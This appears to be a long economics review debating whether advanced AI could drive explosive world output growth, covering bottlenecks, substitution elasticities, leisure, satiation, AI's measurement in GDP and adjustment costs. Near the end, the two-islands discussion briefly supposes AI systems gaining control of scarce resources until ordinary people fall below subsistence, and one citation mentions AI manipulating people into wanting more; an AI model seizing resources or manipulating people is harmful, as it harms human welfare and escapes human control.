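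The same distinction limits how much we can learn about advanced AI from past estimates. Vollrath pointed Davidson to older work by Robert Solow and Olivier de La Grandville, in which output per person can keep growing through investment alone if machines replace workers easily enough, and suggested that AI might bring this about. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) also find that growth can accelerate if AI makes capital a good enough substitute for labour, depending on which other inputs stay fixed. Tasks could remain strong complements throughout, since a hospital would still need both diagnosis and nursing even if machines did both.

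The formula also applies σ to changes far larger than any that economists have observed. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, which discusses work that people can and cannot do remotely, points out that σ is a local measure. It describes small substitutions between inputs near their present proportions, and there is little reason to expect it to stay constant if one input grows enormously. A firm might find uses for ten times as much legal advice, but with a million times as much it would probably run out of legal questions, and σ would fall close to zero. Over several years, however, firms can redesign products to need less of whatever is scarce, which would raise σ. So the table is more useful for showing that scarce tasks matter than for predicting when growth would stop.

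### When more machines do not help

Davidson's simple case assumes that once machines can do everything, twice as many machines produce twice as much. In his fourth premise, Ben Jones doubts that this holds for much of what people buy. This objection goes further than the usual worry that AI will be unable to do some jobs.

Travel is his main example. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but a second one does not bring the passenger home any sooner, and enough of them would cause traffic jams. People mainly want a faster journey, which requires a better kind of vehicle. He makes the same point about treating a broken bone and eating a good meal. These examples matter because transport, health care and restaurants are all large industries.

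Some of this is too pessimistic. A passenger who can work or sleep in a self-driving car benefits even if the trip still takes an hour, and doubling the number of ambulances would bring help sooner in many places. But the problem remains even when AI designs the new vehicles. A vehicle 1,000 times as fast as a car on a motorway would be fast enough to escape Earth's gravity. For travel to become vastly more valuable, most of the gain will have to come from something other than speed.

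Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) partly answer this objection in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of arguments on both sides. In their model, output is Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology, K is the number of machines, and β measures how much output rises as machines are added. Davidson's simple case sets β at 1. Even if ideas are as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues estimated, growth keeps accelerating as long as β is above about 0.68, which means that doubling the number of machines raises output by more than about 60%.

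This deals with the claim that a moderate loss of efficiency would prevent explosive growth, but it does not cover the cases Jones has in mind. A fixed β means every doubling of machines raises output by the same percentage. If people also need things that machines cannot multiply, each doubling adds less than the one before. Suppose half of all spending goes on such things and σ is 0.5. The first doubling of machines in the other half raises output by 33% and the second by 20%, both well below what Erdil and Besiroglu's condition requires. So even after AI has taken over every job, whether it brings explosive growth could depend on the size of the part of the economy that machines cannot multiply. Neither Ben Jones nor Davidson estimated its size.

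### What happens to spending

Vollrath made a similar argument about the products people buy, without reference to how firms make them. It has four steps:

1. People treat most broad groups of products, such as shoes and live concerts, as complements. They want some of each.
2. AI will not improve all products at exactly the same speed.
3. The growth of total productivity is the average of its growth in each product, weighted by spending.
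4. Spending moves away from the fast-improving products, so the average falls towards the rate of the slowest.

As evidence for the first step, Vollrath pointed to manufacturing, whose productivity has grown much faster than that of services while its share of output has declined. When refrigerators become cheaper, people spend the savings on services such as holidays, surgery or classes rather than on more refrigerators. This is good evidence that spending shifts toward services as manufacturing improves, but it does not measure σ directly, because people also tend to want more services as they grow richer.

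He gave an example in which productivity rises 50% a year in product A and 10% in product B. If people start by spending equally on both, the weighted average is 30%, just enough to count as explosive. Suppose that prices fall in line with productivity. A's price relative to B's then drops by about 27% a year, and after ten years it is 4.5% of what it was. With σ at 0.5, people respond by buying almost five times as much A relative to B, so spending on A falls from equal to spending on B to about a fifth of it. Growth in the tenth year is

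(0.175 × 50%) + (0.825 × 10%) = about 17%.

After twenty years it is about 12%. With Davidson's σ of two-thirds, it would still have fallen to around 20% by the tenth year. Faster progress in A would not solve the problem, because A's price would fall sooner and spending would shift faster. If A's productivity doubled every year and B's never improved, growth would eventually stop.

But even this economy's output grows about sevenfold in ten years, compared with nearly fourteenfold if growth had stayed at 30%. The two-product example is also a very simplified picture of an economy. Vollrath's argument depends on how fast the slowest important product improves, and he allowed that AI might raise productivity quickly everywhere. If the slowest of them improved by 20% a year, growth would settle at about that rate, which is seven times today's rate but too slow to count as explosive.

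New products are another exception. If AI invents a product C that people want, spending will shift to it, and growth can stay high at least for a while. Once C becomes cheap, it faces the same pressure as A, so keeping growth high depends on a continuing supply of sufficiently different inventions. The formula for the output ceiling doesn't account for this because it assumes a fixed set of tasks.

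Davidson suggested a third exception, which Vollrath accepted. Countries competing for military power might not spend less on weapons as weapons became cheaper, since each would want more than its rivals, so σ could in effect be above 1. In the two-product example, a σ of 2 would raise growth to about 48% after ten years, because people would spend nearly everything on the fast-improving product. An arms race could therefore produce explosive growth in measured output, though it would make few people better off.

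### Whether AI could move on to the next bottleneck

Davidson's reply to Ben Jones accepted that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI were confined to services, but argued that a great deal could happen before then. Highly skilled thinking is scarce, so making it plentiful would be very valuable. Copies of one AI expert could offer as much medical advice, teaching or business consulting as people wanted. AI could also coach plumbers and factory workers in real time and, with suitable robots, direct manufacturing and construction. The large gaps in pay between skilled and unskilled workers suggest that good guidance could raise output considerably.

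Jones answered that there would be no such delay, because prices must respond as soon as supply increases or nobody would buy the extra services. He is right about the timing, but this does not reduce the eventual gain. With Davidson's σ of two-thirds, if AI doubles output every year in half of all tasks, total output rises by 37% in the first year, 30% in the second, 23% in the third and 17% in the fourth. Total output approaches the fourfold increase that Davidson calculated, but growth falls below 30% after two years.

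Keeping growth at 30% would require AI to improve faster every year. AI's half of the economy would have to produce 1.8 times its starting output after one year, 30 times after four and almost 700 times after five. A real economy is therefore unlikely to sustain 30% growth for close to the 5.3 years that Davidson's figure allows, unless AI spreads to more tasks in the meantime.

Davidson's stronger reply was that AI would spread to other kinds of work. Once people had all the services they wanted, AI systems could turn to medical research, or design robots to do construction work. They might find ways to extend life radically, for which people would pay enormous sums. Vollrath agreed that health was different from refrigerators, since people will probably always want more of it. Davidson's reply depends on AI being able to move between very different kinds of work, as human workers do. If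 it can, spending will keep shifting towards tasks that AI is about to improve, but otherwise the bottlenecks will remain.

Historically, automation seems to have raised growth by moving machines into new tasks. Chad Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US private business improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers improve at theirs. They also estimate that if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. These estimates depend heavily on how many tasks machines have taken over, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research to classify lists of tasks. If the true pace of automation was half the measured pace, the estimated lead of machines over workers falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

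They also built a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If the future resembles the past, growth rises only to about 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than without the acceleration. (In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put this gain at 19%, a figure unrelated to the 19% for cognitive labour.) In a faster version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, or 13% in Chad Jones's May slides, and income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

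These results support Ben Jones more on when explosive growth would arrive than on whether it would. Bottlenecks delay the acceleration for decades, but in the faster version growth still becomes explosive before 2100 unless some bottlenecks are permanent. The slower version is also less reassuring to sceptics than it looks. Its central case is so close to the threshold for explosive growth that growth would eventually reach 19% a year, though far in the future. A case in which people keep 3% of tasks forever and one in which machines take over every task look the same for the next 75 years, so economic data could not show in time which was happening.

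*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) argues that the model contains little that is specific to AI. Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model's structure but expects robots that can do most human work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Some bottlenecks, such as energy, would remain, but human labour would no longer be one of them, and Bayesian Investor thinks σ would then cease to matter. However, σ would still determine how badly an energy shortage limited the rest of the economy. An energy shortage might be easier to overcome than a labour shortage, though, because people can build power stations much faster than they can raise and train workers.

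This criticism is strongest on the pace of automation. Chad Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, but none of their data go beyond 2023. Bayesian Investor points to the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. However, METR's tasks are mostly in software, where fast progress is already a premise of the bottleneck argument. Chad Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Predictions about these jobs depend on robots and on whom people want to look after them, and METR's figures provide little evidence about either.

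Erdil and Besiroglu, whose work Open Philanthropy supported, consider nine objections to explosive growth, including bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, much higher than Ben Jones does. They complain, with some justification, that people who cite bottlenecks rarely calculate how much growth a given bottleneck would allow. They also warn against high confidence in explosive growth, because land, energy and capital might be hard to expand quickly.

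Their definition of explosive growth is much easier to meet than Davidson's, so their estimate contradicts the low ceilings less directly than it appears to. They require world output to exceed its previous peak by 30% in a single year, whereas Davidson's forecasts require more than ten years of such growth. They argue that a short burst of automation could be enough. If σ is 0.3, automating half the economy within a year would raise output by 35%, which would satisfy their definition even if growth then returned to normal. If σ is 0.2, the increase would be less than 30%.

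### Bottlenecks inside a single job

The same arithmetic applies within a single line of work. Making software involves deciding what to build, writing the code, checking that it works and persuading people to use it. If coding makes up half the cost of a release and σ is 0.3, tripling the amount of code with AI would increase the number of releases by only about 30%. An AI system that also did the testing and planning would remove some of the constraint.

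In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that we should stop training radiologists. Chad Jones notes in the May slides that there are now more radiologists and that they are paid more. He explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so AI that takes over part of the job can make the rest more valuable. The example fits the argument about bottlenecks, though numbers and pay could also have risen because patients needed more scans. Jones expects wages to fall where AI takes over every task in a job, as it might for Uber drivers.

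## Why faster productivity growth might not raise measured output

Three of the reviewers pointed out that even without bottlenecks in production, output might grow far more slowly than technology improves. Vollrath thought people would use much of the productivity gain to work less. Gaggl thought they might eventually have as much as a person can consume. Korinek thought AI systems might do a great deal that the usual measure of output leaves out.

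Productivity, output, consumption and welfare do not always rise together. If a new oven lets a baker make twice as many loaves an hour, the baker's productivity has doubled. If the baker then works half as long, output stays the same, but welfare rises because the baker has more free time. If the baker works the same hours and spends the extra money on a second oven, output rises but consumption does not, because consumption is only the part of output that people use now instead of investing. And if the neighbours already have nearly all the bread they want, extra loaves raise their consumption but hardly improve their lives.

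### Working less

Vollrath accepted that AI might make productivity grow very fast. He objected to the step from productivity to GWP:

1. Output equals productivity multiplied by inputs, which include the hours people work and the machines they use.
2. People tend to work less as they grow richer.
3. If productivity grew explosively, people would be rich within a few years of starting work.
4. They would then supply fewer inputs, so output could stand still while productivity soared.

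To illustrate the third premise, he imagined a 21-year-old who starts work when productivity is growing by 30% a year. If only a third of that growth reaches wages, pay rises by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. By 35 the worker earns nearly four times the starting wage, before any promotions or returns on savings, and could retire. The worker could also choose the 15-hour week that the economist John Maynard Keynes speculated about, or work one year and backpack in Tibet the next.

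Vollrath wrote that GWP would not change if inputs fell by 30% a year while productivity rose by 30%. A 23% fall would be enough to offset the productivity growth, because 1.3 × 0.77 is about 1. But inputs could not keep falling at that pace for long. A 40-hour week that shrank by 23% a year would be down to 15 hours in less than four years and to under three hours in ten. People would then have little working time left to give up, while productivity could keep rising. If the move from 40 hours to 15 took ten years instead, and the use of machines fell at the same rate, output would still grow by about 18% a year, though this is below Davidson's threshold of 30%.

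Hours worked fall as countries grow richer, but much more slowly than in Vollrath's example. The economists Timo Boppart and Per Krusell found that hours in the United States and other countries have fallen by a little under half a percent a year, roughly halving over 150 years. If output per hour grew by about 2% a year over that time, hours fell by about 0.2% for each 1% rise. If output per hour grew by 30% a year, the same response would reduce hours by about 5% a year, and output would still grow by about 23% a year.

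Comparisons between individuals give weaker support. Alexander Bick, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and David Lagakos found that adults in poor countries work considerably more than those in rich ones, but that within the richest countries, better-paid people work at least as many hours as others. None of this evidence covers wages that double every seven years, and people might respond to such growth by working either less or more. Vollrath's worker could afford to retire at 35, but would be giving up a wage that was about to double again.

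### When machines do the work

Davidson asked what would happen if AI took over much of goods production as well as research, so that people could work less without reducing output. Vollrath agreed that if production needed hardly any inputs, output and productivity would grow at the same rate. But he doubted that this would happen in the next 50 to 100 years, because he expected people to reduce their use of machines much more slowly than their use of labour.

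Davidson had instead meant that production would still use machines but no workers, which gives the equation from his main argument, Y = A × K. Vollrath replied that this was "probably eventually right".

After that concession, leisure no longer supports the argument, because if machines do everything, people can retire at 21 without reducing output. Vollrath gave explosive growth in GWP a near-zero probability in a world where AI can replace people in every task, so in that world his objection has to rest on what people want.

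He suggested that as machines became more productive, people might choose to have fewer of them. "How many robot servants can one family use?" he asked. He meant that people eventually run out of reasons to want another robot, as they do with refrigerators. He did not mean the kind of weak spending that causes recessions.

Keeping output flat in this way would take a drastic change in behaviour. If each machine became 30% more productive every year, people would have to reduce the number in use by 23% a year. If they only stopped buying new machines, and a tenth of the existing ones wore out each year, output would still grow by 17% a year. Owners would also have to leave working machines idle, which they would do only if nobody wanted what those machines could make. However, Barkan (2024) showed in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* that higher productivity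 can reduce output in an idealised economy where new technology lets machines work without labour.

Davidson then asked about robots that could mine raw materials and build the factories to make more robots. He assumed that they were no use for some services, such as massages or the work of a priest, and that beyond a certain number, more robot butlers would be a nuisance. People might stop once they had built enough robots for their immediate needs, but they might also build vast numbers to do medical research or gain a military advantage.

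Vollrath thought people might keep building robots for medical research, because the demand for health may have no limit. He suggested that this demand might even grow faster as life became more comfortable, because people would have more reason to want to live longer. Past spending partly supports this view. Trammell said in the interview with Epoch AI that people and societies have tended to spend a larger share of their income on medicine as they grow richer, although the share has recently dipped in the United States and some other rich countries.

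This concession weakens Vollrath's case more than his others do. Statisticians count new machines and research as investment, so building more research robots would raise GWP even before they produced a cure. One unlimited want could be enough to keep output growing, provided that more machines helped to satisfy it. If medical research had to wait for long clinical trials, people might not want so many robots.

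### If everyone lived like Jeff Bezos

Davidson had another reason to doubt that people would soon run out of wants. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the US average, so raising everyone to the US average would multiply GWP by about six. Some people already have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the US average, and raising everyone to their level would multiply GWP by 60 to 6,000.

Vollrath thought the gap between rich and poor countries was a good counter-argument. Billions of people still lack goods that are ordinary in rich countries, and he accepted that it might take 100 years for limits on demand to matter. But he pointed out that at 30% growth everyone would soon become rich. A sixfold increase, for example, would take less than seven years.

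Vollrath did not accept the comparison with the very rich. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has perhaps 60,000 times Vollrath's wealth but far fewer than 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Vollrath thought most of Bezos's income went into investments, which he said were not part of GDP. He thought much of the rest went into things that are deliberately slow to make, such as a suit made from yarn that Peruvian villagers spin by hand. Buying existing shares does not add to GDP, as Vollrath said, but spending on new factories or machines does.

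Davidson was still puzzled, because he thought average consumption would rise to Bezos's level if everyone consumed what Bezos consumes and prices stayed the same. Vollrath answered with an example economy of 99 ordinary people and one Bezos. Each ordinary person consumes one unit of goods, which takes one unit of inputs to make. Bezos consumes 10,000 units, each of which takes two units of inputs.

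| | Now | If everyone consumes what Bezos does |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 99 + 10,000 = 10,099 | 1,000,000 |
| Inputs | 99 + 20,000 = 20,099 | 2,000,000 |
| Productivity (output ÷ inputs) | 0.502 | 0.500 |

Productivity falls from 0.502 to 0.5 in the example, which shows that people can consume far more without becoming more productive. But output rises about 99-fold, as much as it would in 17.5 years of 30% annual growth, while inputs rise about 100-fold. This is the opposite of what Vollrath needs to support his conclusion about GWP.

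The obstacle is finding a hundred times as many inputs, which human workers could not supply. If total inputs stayed at 20,099, switching everyone to Bezos's kind of goods would leave output almost unchanged, at about 10,050. Machines that could build more machines might supply the extra inputs, but that is Davidson's case for explosive growth. The example therefore supports Vollrath only if inputs cannot grow much.

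Even the small drop in productivity depends on how he counts. He counts a hand-spun suit and an ordinary one as one unit each, but statisticians weight products by price. If the hand-spun suit takes twice the inputs and costs twice as much, it counts as two ordinary suits. Productivity then stays the same, and output rises as much as inputs do.

Vollrath's stronger point is that some of these goods, such as bespoke suits, may never become easier to make, because people buy them for the work that goes into them. He did not want dinner at a nice restaurant with his wife to be faster or more efficient. He also predicted, in what he called pure speculation, that people would deliberately return to handmade goods and traditional services as AI sped up other work. If he is right, part of the economy will always need human work, and people who can afford to retire at 35 may not want to do it. Spending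 would then shift towards these goods, which would hold back growth, as in the Baumol argument.

Vollrath left open how soon such limits would matter. Productivity might stop rising at twice today's level, or at 10, 100 or 1,000 times that level, and he was willing to believe the highest figures. At 30% a year, a hundredfold rise takes nearly 18 years and a thousandfold rise takes 26, while Davidson's forecasts concern growth that lasts just over ten years. Vollrath thought growth would slow on the way to the limit, so it might never reach 30%. Still, limits this distant are hard to reconcile with a near-zero probability of explosive growth.

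Vollrath was no less sceptical two years later. In July 2023 he published a post in *Economic Growth Blog* called "Will AI cause explosive economic growth?", subtitled "You don't even need to read this. The answer is No." That matches his near-zero probability of explosive growth in GWP. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the 20% he gave for explosive growth in productivity, since the title refers to economic growth.

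### A ceiling on consumption

Gaggl tried to work out how long explosive growth could continue before people had everything they could use. He assumed that AI did all the work, that people stayed in charge and owned what it produced, and that the only reason to produce more was human consumption. He thought consumption must have a maximum because nobody lives forever and the Earth has limited space.

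As a rough figure for it, he used the amount by which Bill Gates's wealth grew between 2017 and 2018, about $4 billion. World income per person was about $23,000 at the time, so average income would have to rise about 174,000-fold. At 30% a year, the time this takes is

ln(174,000) ÷ ln(1.3) = 46 years.

At 2% growth a year, it would take about 609 years. Gaggl also considered larger populations. If the population doubled to 15 billion, an estimate of what the Earth can support, everyone could reach the maximum in under 50 years at the faster growth rate. With 100 billion people, it would take about 56 years. At 2% growth, it would take 600 to 800 years in all these cases.

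A rise in someone's wealth is a poor measure of their consumption, for the reason Vollrath gave about Bezos. The most a person could consume may be much less than $4 billion a year, but because growth compounds, a far lower maximum would not make growth end much sooner.

| Ceiling on yearly income per person | Years to reach it at 30% growth | Years to reach it at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $318,000 | 10 | 132 |
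| $4 million | 20 | 260 |
| $40 million | 28 | 377 |
| $4 billion | 46 | 609 |

Satiation would end explosive growth within ten years only if people wanted to spend no more than about $318,000 a year each, and many people already spend more. Gaggl's calculation is therefore a good argument against explosive growth lasting for generations, but it doesn't rule out the growth Davidson had in mind.

Davidson replied that research could keep improving what people consume without using more resources. Gaggl agreed and added that people who had enough of everything might want more variety. Innovation and happiness could then continue to rise even if GWP per person did not. Conversely, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that AI systems might increase measured consumption by manipulating people into wanting more, without making them better off.

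Trammell told Epoch AI that a single number cannot capture improvements in what people consume, and gave the example of an economy whose only product is horses. People in the Golden Horde, a Mongol successor state, rode horses, drank their milk and used their skins. More horses made life better, but no number of them would have given anyone the life of a middle-class American today. Yet a measure of consumption that doubles whenever the number of horses doubles can rise without limit. Measured growth could stay high long after people stopped gaining much from it.

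New products can also lower measured growth. In another of Trammell's examples, a technological advance automates production of an existing good and makes a new one possible. For 14 years productivity in both grows by 30% a year, and people put all the extra capacity into the new good, until the old one accounts for only a sixty-seventh of spending. Productivity then doubles every year in the old good and stops rising in the new one. The old good's share of spending stays the same, so GDP growth is 100% ÷ 67, or about 1.5% a year. Without the new good, measured growth would have been 100%, but everyone would have been worse off.

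Trammell does not consider this a strong reason to expect slow growth after full automation. Measured growth in the example is also explosive for 14 years before it slows. But the example shows that GDP can grow slowly while the way people live changes enormously. Coey (2025) makes a similar point about slow growth caused by the Baumol effect.

Gaggl also assumed that people would share the output fairly evenly. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers what might happen if they did not. If AI took over most jobs and wages collapsed, it is unclear who would buy the extra output. Firms that expected weak demand might stop investing, and the economy could shrink.

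*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses the term "Ghost GDP" for the gap between growth in measured output and growth in the income that supports most consumption, chiefly wages. The gap arises because owners of capital spend a smaller share of their income than workers do. The problem would be less severe if AI quickly lowered consumer prices. The argument concerns how the gains are distributed more than whether GWP can explode. Owners' spending on more machines also counts toward GWP, so GWP could grow very fast for a time while most people gained little.

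### Korinek's two islands

Gaggl's calculation depends on people staying in charge, and he wondered whether they would. Korinek considered an economy in which AI systems use a growing share of resources for themselves. GWP counts only final goods and services, and statisticians treat the electricity and maintenance an AI system needs as intermediate goods, which producers use up to make something else. AI systems could therefore use more and more resources without adding much to GWP. If they drove up the price of energy, human GDP might fall.

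Korinek asked readers to picture two islands, one with humans and one with AIs. The humans sell simple goods such as oil, and their technology hardly improves. The AIs sell them amazing services, and AI technology doubles every year. But these services are only a small part of what humans buy, and humans pay more for energy every year, which offsets some of the benefit. So human GDP rises modestly while AI GDP almost doubles each year, and this could continue indefinitely. He said that an AI take-off with a relatively stagnant human economy was one of his central scenarios.

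The humans in this example should be better off than he suggests because they sell oil, and each barrel would buy more of the AIs' services as the price of oil rises. Real GDP would leave out much of that gain because it measures how much oil the humans produce, rather than what they can buy with it. But if a few people, or the AIs, owned the oil, more expensive energy would make many humans poorer.

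In the example, the AIs on the other island keep their income and spend it on themselves. Today companies own AI systems, and the profits go to human shareholders, who can spend them on houses or holidays. The islands' economies would separate as Korinek describes only if competition kept those profits small or AI systems gained control of resources.

Korinek has taken the second possibility seriously for years. His *Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2018) noted that computer programs already made many corporate decisions, such as screening applicants for jobs and loans, and that it was becoming less clear who controls whom. Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes a scenario of Korinek's in which superintelligent machines or enhanced humans command so many scarce resources that ordinary people fall below subsistence. Output could grow very fast in that scenario even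 as human welfare collapsed.

### What statisticians would count

When an AI system drafts contracts for a law firm, the electricity it uses is one of the costs of the firm's services, so Korinek is right that statisticians would count it twice if they added it to the value of those services. But an AI economy that doubled every year would probably also need more machines, and Korinek acknowledges that statisticians count new server farms as investment. Since 2008, international accounting rules have also treated research and development as investment. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey 2026) treats the training of AI models the same way, so the electricity used for training becomes part of the cost of an asset.

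AI investment already affects GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the boom in spending on AI and other information technology as supporting demand to an exceptional degree. Imported chips add nothing to US GDP because statisticians subtract imports, but the chips count towards GWP because some country produces them.

Whether an AI economy could double every year without much effect on GWP depends largely on prices. Suppose that AI investment starts at 1% of GWP and doubles in quantity each year, while the rest of the economy stands still. If the price of AI investment stays the same, GWP growth passes 30% in the seventh year. If the price halves every year, AI investment remains at 1% of spending and adds only about one percentage point a year to growth, however long the doubling continues. Korinek's scenario therefore works only if AI becomes cheaper about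 as fast as it expands, or improves through better software that requires few extra machines.

### How large the AI island is

Korinek has since tried to measure the AI island. He and Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada define "AI GDP" as what the US AI industry produces for others, plus its investment in new models, minus the electricity and labour it buys from the human economy. They started from data on electricity use, worked out how many hours of computing it could power, and valued those hours at the rental price of the chips.

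| Part of US AI GDP in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour in data centres and AI services | −11.3 |
| Total | 250.7 |

The total value of what the AI industry produced is about as large as the revenue of US passenger airlines, and electricity is less than 5% of it. But many of the inputs are rough assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey had little information on how companies divide their computing between training models and running them, so they assumed an even split. They also set revenue from AI services at 1.5 times the cost of the computing used to provide them.

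In dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145% in both 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for quality, they put its growth at more than 2,600% a year. Most of the difference comes from falling prices. They tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests and found that the price per token, roughly a fragment of a word, fell by about 97% a year. But models used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year, so the price of a given result fell by about 94% a year. In a shorter policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), they attribute more of the growth in AI production to better algorithms than to either additional data centres or better chips.

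This resembles the two islands, because the AI island produces far more each year but has to sell it at ever lower prices. But spending on AI has grown too. Five more years of 145% growth would take AI GDP from $250 billion to about $22 trillion, which would show up clearly in national statistics. Unless growth in spending slows sharply, the AI island will soon stop being a small part of the economy.

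The quality-adjusted figure may also be a poor measure of what AI is worth to people. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that users may value extra speed and power highly up to a point and very little beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. But revenue understates how much people benefit from AI services, because many use them for free.

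Hidden growth of this kind cannot have been explosive so far. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all improvements in AI had passed directly into final products, real US GDP growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound, and do not claim that official figures are currently far wrong. Earlier research on the internet and computer chips found errors in measured output, but the errors were too small to explain why productivity growth had slowed.

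They think AI could eventually be different because it may replace workers instead of only helping them. Customers would then compare the price of an AI service with a human wage instead of the price of last year's model. Prices might fall more slowly or even rise, and AI's growth could begin to show up in GDP, perhaps abruptly. They also leave open the possibility that the two economies will remain decoupled. This is a change of emphasis from the review, which said the two economies could drift apart indefinitely. If AI that replaces workers would reconnect them, Korinek's objection is weakest for that kind of AI, which is the kind that matters most to Davidson.

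A company that can choose among several AI suppliers does not need to pay any of them as much as it once paid its staff. Competition could therefore keep pushing the price of AI towards the cost of computing, even after AI had replaced most workers. Much of what AI produced would then add little to measured output.

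## Adjustment costs, institutions and political resistance

Ben Jones doubted that societies could adjust fast enough for 30% growth, even if AI could do every job and people wanted everything it could make. Companies would have to replace their equipment, many people would have to accept that their skills had lost their value, and countries that barely use current technology would have to adopt even newer technology.

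### What 30% growth would mean

Jones began by calculating that at 30% growth a year, income per person doubles every 2.5 years and is 1,000 times higher after 25 years. The 1,000-fold figure is a little too high, because the doubling time is 2.64 years, which gives a rise of about 700-fold. His figure of a 250 billion-fold rise over a century is right.

| Time at 30% growth | Rise in output | Time needed at 3% growth |
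|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3-fold | 9 years |
| 10 years | 14-fold | 89 years |
| 25 years | about 700-fold | 222 years |
| 100 years | about 250 billion-fold | 888 years |

Since US income is now about 100 times the starvation level, Jones concluded that 25 years of such growth would require ten times all the gains of human history. With the corrected figure, a 700-fold rise, it would be seven times. But growth compounds, so counting doublings is fairer. A 100-fold rise is 6.6 doublings and a 700-fold rise is 9.5, so those 25 years would bring about 1.4 times as many doublings of income as all of history so far.

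Davidson replied that income per person leaves out much of that progress, because for most of history better technology fed more people instead of making them richer. Total output in Roodman's series has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE. By that measure, 25 years of 30% growth would match a little over 60% of humanity's progress since then. Jones accepted the point and admitted that he may have overstated his comparison.

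He said he had also picked 25 years arbitrarily, and that he found a sustained run of 30% growth hardest to believe. A burst of building might raise output by 30% in a single year, but Davidson's forecasts require more than ten such years in a row. Some of the obstacles below would mainly delay the start of this growth, and others would mainly end it early.

### Replacing equipment and infrastructure

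Jones expected growth this fast to need new kinds of equipment, not just more of the old kinds. In his April 2026 talk, he compared a trip from Illinois to California by covered wagon, which took five or six months, with the same trip by jet, which takes less than five hours. The jet is about 800 times as fast, which is roughly the factor by which the whole economy would grow in 25 years at 30% a year. That improvement took about a century, during which people built railways, roads, airports and an aircraft industry, and stables and coach drivers were no longer needed. Economists use the term creative destruction for this process, in which new methods make old businesses, machines and skills worthless.

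Suppose growth came only from adding machines, a tenth of them wore out each year, and society invested half of its output. For the stock of machines to grow by 30% a year, investment would have to equal 40% of the stock's value, so every $100 of machines would have to yield $80 of output a year. If society invested only a fifth of its output, they would have to yield $200. Erdil and Besiroglu value the US capital stock at $70 trillion. US GDP was about $28 trillion in 2023, or $40 for every $100 of capital, and most of that paid for human work.

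Their own calculation is more favourable. It starts from the cost of enough computing to replace one worker, which they put at about $15,000. In their model, growth passes 30% if

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that society saves and invests. At $15,000, saving a fifth is enough. They point out that this leaves out robots, and that an industrial robot costs around $100,000. Adding one robot to every AI worker would raise the required saving rate from 20% to about 83%, which no society would accept. Robots would become cheaper as factories made more of them, and many jobs need no robot at all. Still, the result depends heavily on how much of the work is physical.

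Davidson answered that AI could raise output a great deal without new infrastructure, by providing services such as legal advice, therapy and entertainment. But these services still need data centres. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports Goldman Sachs economists' estimates that annual US investment in AI hardware is now $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. Construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend, up from 212,000 in the bank's figures six months earlier. So companies can move capital into AI quickly when they expect a profit, but even growth in digital services has needed an unusual amount of concrete, steel and electrical equipment.

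In Korinek and McKelvey's accounts, electricity costs equal less than 5% of the value of the US AI industry's output, so AI companies could afford to pay several times the present price. Paying more would draw power from other users immediately, but new power stations and transmission lines take years to build. In the short run, a shortage of power would therefore slow AI growth more than the price of power would.

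Erdil and Besiroglu consider how far people could expand their use of energy and land in the longer run. About 1,100 times as much solar energy reaches the Earth as people use, and there is about 67 times as much habitable land as built-up land. If efficiency never improved, 30% annual growth would use up the land in 16 years and the energy in 27. People would not build on all habitable land, so the practical limits would arrive sooner unless each unit of output needed less and less land and energy. These limits affect how long such growth could last but do little to stop it from starting.

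China is the best precedent for building this fast. Its economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, and Davidson notes in the Open Philanthropy report that explosive growth, at 30% a year, would be only about three times as fast. But the difference compounds, so the 14-fold growth that would take ten years at 30% takes 29 years at 9.5%. China was also mostly installing equipment that other countries had already invented. Davidson also points out that people successfully manage businesses that grow by 30% a year, but a growing business hires workers and buys machines from the rest of the economy, and the world economy has no such outside source.

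Creative destruction is a smaller physical obstacle than Jones suggests. A new kind of aircraft can make the old ones nearly worthless, but the old ones can still fly, so the economy keeps their output until the replacements are ready. The owners bear the loss, and how they respond is a political matter.

### Resistance from those who would lose

Jones expected airlines, pilots, doctors and lawyers to fight any technology that made them obsolete. He also thought governments were unlikely to soon dismiss most of their own staff, who often belong to powerful unions. Rich countries already struggle to deal with workers displaced by automation and trade at 2% or 3% growth.

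Davidson agreed that this could cause significant delays. He thought that where the law required a qualified person, AI might do most of the work while the professional gave legal approval. Jones answered that if professionals are still needed for part of the job, the bottleneck returns and AI "doesn't get you very far".

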